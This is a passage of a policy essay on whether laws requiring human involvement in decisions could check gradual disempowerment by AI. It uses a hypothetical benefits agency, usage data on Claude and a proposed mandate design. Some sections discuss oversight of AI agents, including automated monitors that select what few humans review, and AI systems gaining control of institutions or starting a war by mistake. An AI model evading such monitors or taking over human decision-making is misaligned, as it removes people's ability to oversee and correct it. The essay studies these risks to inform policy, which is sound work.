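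Self-driving lorries are more controversial. A Californian bill of 2023 would have required a human safety operator in each one, partly to protect the state's 60,000 lorry drivers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with him, because a person who can override the vehicle might make it less safe. She wants lawmakers to keep safety separate from employment and to help displaced workers through retraining, taxes and social welfare. Her argument is a serious challenge to anyone who defends a mandate as a safety rule but wants it mainly to preserve jobs. But a legislature may openly pass a law for both purposes, and if it doesn't pass one, displaced workers won't necessarily get the help she recommends.

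She supports her argument with the American road safety agency's figure that human error is responsible for 94% of serious crashes. A machine wouldn't necessarily avoid all of those crashes, since it may make errors of its own. Her aviation example is also limited evidence. Airliners may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically at certain altitudes if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. The rule takes a task away from the pilots because the machine does it better, but leaves them in the cockpit to take over if the autopilot fails. The example shows that lawmakers can require automation of a task without excluding people from the whole process.

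The reply based on dignity is that the older laws aim to have people take part in decisions about other people, which a more accurate score doesn't achieve. An applicant may reasonably want someone to hear why she missed her payments, even if this doesn't change the decision. Lobel could answer that a rushed or prejudiced clerk does little for anyone's dignity, and that human involvement seriously harms an applicant if it leads to her being wrongly refused a loan. Both points seem right, so it matters what the human is there to do. A person can explain a refusal and listen to the applicant's response without having the power to alter scores on instinct.

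Contestability is harder to reconcile with a ban on human intervention. To contest a decision, the applicant must be able to reach someone who can change it. A program could check whether her data were correct and perhaps read the letter from the hospital. But she may want to argue that a lender shouldn't count an illness against her at all, which challenges the rule the program applies. If the law forbids anyone at the bank to override the program, she can take that argument only to a court or a legislature.

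Lobel's test also depends on knowing which decisions were right. A bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have done so. A system that wrongly refuses a whole group of reliable borrowers may therefore look excellent in the bank's records. Appeals are one way to find such mistakes, so a law could stop loan officers from changing scores on a hunch while still letting a refused applicant bring new evidence to someone with the power to approve the loan.

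## Whether these laws could check gradual disempowerment

Appeals help applicants whom a machine has wrongly refused. But even if a law gave every applicant a fair appeal, a country's banks, ministries and army could still end up needing hardly any human workers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about that outcome. They think institutions serve people partly because they need people to function, and that AI could end this dependence.

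### Why institutions have needed people

Pay for work equals around 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. Most of a café's customers, for example, can afford coffee because somebody needs their work.

States also depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators can ignore elections, but they still need people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

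Oil states suggest what happens when a government's income doesn't depend on its citizens' work. It can do without their taxes and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens (units of text) that AI systems process, predicts that a state living on taxes from AI would similarly lose its incentive to look after its people. The paper overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens lack political power more than money. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also kept taxing its citizens heavily. Institutions that people built while the state needed its citizens may therefore last for some time after it stops needing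 them.

The Gulf states resemble what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily cause that loss or make it irreversible. Human-involvement laws could therefore do some good without keeping people in charge of everything, as long as they preserve a realistic way for people to regain influence.

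### Collaborative and automated use of AI

Companies might keep people involved without any law if people and AI work better together or if users prefer it. Anthropic's Economic Index series tracks how people use its model Claude. It classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user learns something, works through drafts with Claude or asks it to check their work.

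In chat, neither augmentation nor automation has kept a steady lead. Augmentation led by 57% to 43% in the first report, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Automation had overtaken it by September 2025, but Anthropic found augmentation ahead again in November, by 52% to 45%, and PPC Land gives it 53% for February 2026. Claude improved a lot over that year, but people did not steadily become less involved in their conversations with it.

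Businesses can also use Claude outside chat by building it into their own software through a programming interface (API). Anthropic described automated use there as still dominant in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving from chat to the API, where workflows have less need for a person. Yet the automated share of API use fell sharply in the same data. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the workflows are classified, so it is hard to tell whether people became more involved.

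The June report has better evidence on product design. Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work by itself for hours. To produce a blog post, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher overall. About two thirds of that gap arose because people handed over more of the work on the same tasks. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used the same model, Sonnet, so Anthropic thinks the product probably matters more than the model. Some of the difference may arise because people who want to delegate choose Claude Code. But if the product matters even half as much as it seems to, an employer can greatly reduce its staff's part in the work by buying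 a different tool.

Users' wishes may not prevent this. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. Over half hoped for an economy in which people collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Each user may be right to hand over a dull task, but doing so doesn't mean choosing an economy that no longer needs them.

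Anthropic's offices may show where this leads. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from the same study, that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input and that junior technical hiring dropped from 27% to 9%.

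The company still needs its people because the agents stand idle without them, but this also gives it a reason to make the agents wait less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could continue. An institution that sees human judgement as an expensive bottleneck removes it. Its staff then lose the skill to challenge the machines, and further delegation looks reasonable because the staff have become worse at the work. This is a theory about a future government, not a finding, but a bank or a benefits office could plausibly follow the same steps.

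### From 500 caseworkers to five reviewers

Suppose a benefits agency employs 500 caseworkers, who decide 500,000 claims a year. It buys an AI system that decides claims at least as accurately. Parliament passes a law that permits automated decisions and gives every claimant the right to a human review. The agency keeps five reviewers and dismisses the rest, which cuts its wage bill from €32 million to €320,000 at €40 an hour. If 2% of claimants ask for a review, each reviewer has 2,000 cases a year and 48 minutes for each, far more than most reviewers get. The five are well trained and can overturn any decision or stop the system. The agency complies with Article 22 and, if the system is well designed, with the AI Act.

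A minister then orders the agency to stop paying 50,000 people who have protested against the government. The order is illegal, but a court will take months to rule that it is.

Under the old arrangement, 500 caseworkers would have had to carry out the order, each handling about 100 files. If 150 of them had refused, 15,000 protesters would have kept receiving money until the agency found someone else to handle their files. Officials have obeyed many unjust orders, so nobody could count on 150 refusals. But the minister would have found it very hard to keep the order secret. If each person independently had a 2% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99.9% with 500 caseworkers and about 10% with five reviewers.

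The minister may not need the five reviewers to cooperate. A technician could add a rule to the software that stops the payments, and the reviewers would learn about it when the first appeals arrived. They could restore the payments of people who appealed, but the minister could replace five reviewers within days, whereas replacing 150 caseworkers would take months.

Refusal isn't always admirable. A caseworker might also refuse to pay benefits that parliament has just granted to migrants. An institution that depends on many people is slower to carry out good orders as well as bad ones, and some of the 500 will have been lazy or prejudiced.

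A human-involvement law could prevent the agency's loss only if it made the agency need people again and those people were able to refuse. It would also have to cover the decisions that steer institutions and survive competition from firms and states without such laws. The state that enforces it would have to remain answerable to its citizens.

### Whether law can recreate the need

Laws can partly recreate the need for people. In Italy, for example, a dismissal is void unless a manager makes it. But such laws usually don't require a particular person, so a reviewer's refusal does little to hinder an agency if another clerk will sign. Licensing makes replacement harder, because a hospital whose doctors refuse an order can't use clerks instead.

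The reviewers' leverage also depends on whether the law requires their approval before a decision takes effect. If it does, the five reviewers could stop all 500,000 decisions by going on strike, but if the software decides by default, a strike would stop only the reviews.

A legal need for people is also easier to end than a practical one, because a government can repeal a mandate but can't pass a law to stop needing soldiers or farm workers. Britain and Colorado have already loosened their mandates. Mandates also do little to keep the state dependent on workers for tax revenue. The five reviewers earn €320,000 between them, so the income tax they pay hardly matters to the government. If AI companies provide most of its revenue, it will still have to please them first.

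### Who is in a position to refuse

People can refuse only what they notice. Besides people in the loop and on the loop, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance. This oversight can cover any number of decisions, but it detects harm to individuals late. The five reviewers work this way except on appeals. They would probably notice in their monthly figures if payments to 50,000 people stopped, but they might notice nothing if the minister's list had only 300 names.

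AI companies already oversee their own agents at similar ratios. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Automated monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. This may well be the best use of people's limited attention, but they see only what the monitors select, so they could miss problems with the agents if the monitors are faulty.

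A reviewer who does notice an unjust order must also be able to refuse it without losing her job. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers' jobs, but few other mandates do. Even with that protection, a refusal achieves little if the agency can pass the file to a colleague.

Refusal matters most in the police and the army. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow for the disobedience that human control made possible. A law could require an officer to authorise each strike. But if an AI system chose the target and gave her ten seconds to decide, she would know too little to refuse, much like the insurance doctors who signed claim denials in batches.

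### Budgets, strategy and legislation

Article 22 covers decisions about individuals. It would apply to an automated decision to stop one protester's benefits, but not to a decision to halve the benefits agency's budget or to raise the threshold for disability payments for everyone. The AI Act's high-risk uses also mostly involve decisions about particular people. A company could let an AI system choose its investments, suppliers and factory sites, and in most cases neither law would require a person to review those choices.

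Older laws put people at the top of institutions. Legislators vote on bills, judges give rulings, and company officers sign accounts. Kulveit and colleagues expect many of these people to keep their positions but lose control of what gets decided. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. A minister might have to approve a 900-page budget that an AI system drafted. She is a human in the loop, because the budget can't go forward without her. But if her ministry no longer employs anyone who could write a different one, she can only accept it or ask the same system to try again.

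Decisions about individuals have some influence on policy when there are enough of them. Officials who apply a rule thousands of times partly decide what it means in practice. If 500 caseworkers think a penalty for missed appointments is too harsh, many will find reasons not to impose it, and the ministry will discover that its policy isn't working as planned. A law that required a person to decide every claim would preserve this influence, while a right to request a review preserves very little of it.

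### Competition between firms and states

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight will lose to rivals that hand more control to AI. Employment law may add to this pressure, because employers must pay payroll contributions and meet safety standards for people but have few equivalent duties for AI systems. A law requiring human involvement can reduce the pressure from domestic rivals because it binds them all. If banks must use loan officers, for example, no bank in the country can lawfully gain an advantage by doing without them.

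Mandates for human involvement are likely to last longest in public administration and local services, because these face little foreign competition. A benefits agency has no foreign rivals, and a hospital has few. A software company has many, and if its country requires people to approve each release, customers may buy from abroad.

Countries also compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries forgo the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies will be in countries where people have the least influence. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2% a year with strict mandates while the other grows by 4% without them. After 20 years, the second is 47% larger. Voters in the first country might accept slower growth in return for having a say, but its generals would worry that the other country could spend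 more on weapons.

For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect only limited help from mandates. They list compulsory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies, along with limits on AI's autonomy and ownership of assets. But they warn that such measures often sacrifice something valuable, and that larger sacrifices create stronger incentives to get around the measures. They also think the measures will be much less effective without wide international adoption. In their view, limits on AI's influence will "likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though they may be important steps towards something more robust. The history of human-involvement laws so far mostly supports this view. Organisations have reduced expensive reviews to a signature, and lawmakers have loosened the mandates that covered the most decisions.

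International agreement might be easier to reach on weapons than this suggests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces. Human control would slow a rival's army, which a government would normally welcome, and it would also give that government some protection from a war that an AI system started by mistake. Verification would be difficult, though, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approves its targets.

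### When the state needs its citizens less

A mandate also needs a government willing to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Mandates have a milder version of this problem. A reviewer whose job exists only because of a law may hesitate to refuse an order from the government that can repeal that law.

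*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic. It doubts that democracy can hold the power of AI to account at all, because democratic procedures have always coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence. This goes too far, since unequal democracies have passed many laws that protect workers, including recent ones on dismissal in California and Italy, but they did so while employers and governments still needed workers. *Position* argues that governments should adopt token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, and the same argument applies to mandates for human involvement.

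It also suggests applying these laws to the state first. Requiring people in tax offices, courts and the police might make the government more answerable, because it would still need their cooperation, whereas requiring loan officers in banks does nothing toward that. Since the government itself would have to obey the rule, citizens and officials would need their own right to enforce it in court.

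### Resistance and legal privileges

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He points out that their feedback loops all make matters worse, as if society did not react. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects the professionals whom AI displaces to organise more effectively than earlier workers. He also expects countries to diverge, with the EU perhaps better able than the United States to absorb job losses because of its tradition of protecting workers.

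He mentions "protected roles" as one way to prevent open conflict between people who profit from AI and people who lose from it. Human-involvement laws create such roles, and unions have supported some of these laws, so the laws are evidence for his view that people will react.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about resistance, but his examples are less encouraging than they first appear. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed their scripts. A strike would do the studios little harm if AI could write scripts just as well. Resistance therefore probably works best early, while people still have something to withhold. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts it, so he disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues less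 than his criticism suggests.

Rinehart gives a different reason to doubt that AI will soon make people unnecessary. He objects to Mark Zuckerberg's thought experiment in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, because a human lawyer would still have to file the motion in court. He argues that intelligence isn't the main constraint in much of the economy. He expects the law to determine how deeply AI transforms the economy, for example by settling whether an AI system can hold a licence or represent someone before the state. Lawmakers are still reserving more roles for people. Rinehart counts seven American states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.

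If he is right, institutions will need people for much longer than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest, and lawmakers will have more time to act. But lawyers could keep their monopoly and still become fewer, like the accountants under Italy's Law 132. If a firm needs only two lawyers to check and file the motions that 50 used to write, the other 48 lose their role in the legal system. The transformation could therefore be slower than technologists expect and still leave most people with less influence.

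### A mandate designed to preserve influence

Existing mandates mostly aim to treat individuals fairly. A law meant to keep institutions dependent on people would need different rules. For the benefits agency, it might say that:

- caseworkers decide a random fifth of claims from start to finish, without seeing the software's answer;
- the software may not apply a new rule until caseworkers have applied it to real claims;
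- if a third of those caseworkers refuse because they believe the rule is illegal, the agency must suspend it until a court has ruled;
- the agency may not dismiss, demote or move anyone for refusing, and must publish the number of refusals;
- claimants and staff can enforce these duties in court, and parliament needs a two-thirds majority to repeal them.

Under these rules, the minister's order would reach caseworkers before any payment stopped. At the old workload, a fifth of the claims would keep 100 of them employed, in addition to the five reviewers.

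| | 500 caseworkers | Five reviewers | 100 caseworkers and five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a person decides from the start | 500,000 | None | 100,000 |
| Yearly wages | €32 million | €0.32 million | €6.7 million |
| Chance that someone reveals the order, at 2% each | Over 99.9% | 10% | 88% |

The law would cost the agency €6.4 million a year more than employing the five reviewers alone, or about €13 per claim. It would restore most of the protection against secret orders, because the first hundred people add much more protection than the next four hundred. But 395 caseworkers would still lose their jobs, which would disappoint anyone who supports mandates mainly to preserve employment.

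The random fifth would also keep caseworkers in practice. If the agency had to switch the software off, it could keep paying the most urgent claims and train new staff. This would help keep any disempowerment from becoming permanent.

Some claimants would be worse off. If caseworkers get 5% of claims wrong and the software only 2%, having caseworkers decide the random fifth would produce 3,000 extra wrong decisions a year. The agency could reduce that number by running the software afterwards and having a second caseworker examine any disagreement. Some people would still wait longer or lose money so that the agency continued to need its staff, and Lobel would object to that. The power to refuse would also let officials delay lawful policies they disliked, so a refusal should do no more than suspend a rule until a court decides.

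Budgets and strategy would need a different rule, since a ministry can't assign a random fifth of its budget to a control group. The law could require the ministry to keep enough staff to write a workable budget or strategy without the AI system, and to present it to the minister as an alternative. For the army and the police, the law could require many people, rather than a single commander, to consent before the state uses force against its own citizens. These duties would slow decisions and add to wage costs, and those on armies would probably last only if rival states accepted them too.

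If a country had a million officials in comparable jobs, keeping a fifth of them would cost €12.8 billion a year in wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue partly to subsidise human participation, and such a tax could pay for these posts. Governments would still be tempted to cut them, because the extra staff would look like waste in most years, when no minister gives an order that officials ought to refuse.
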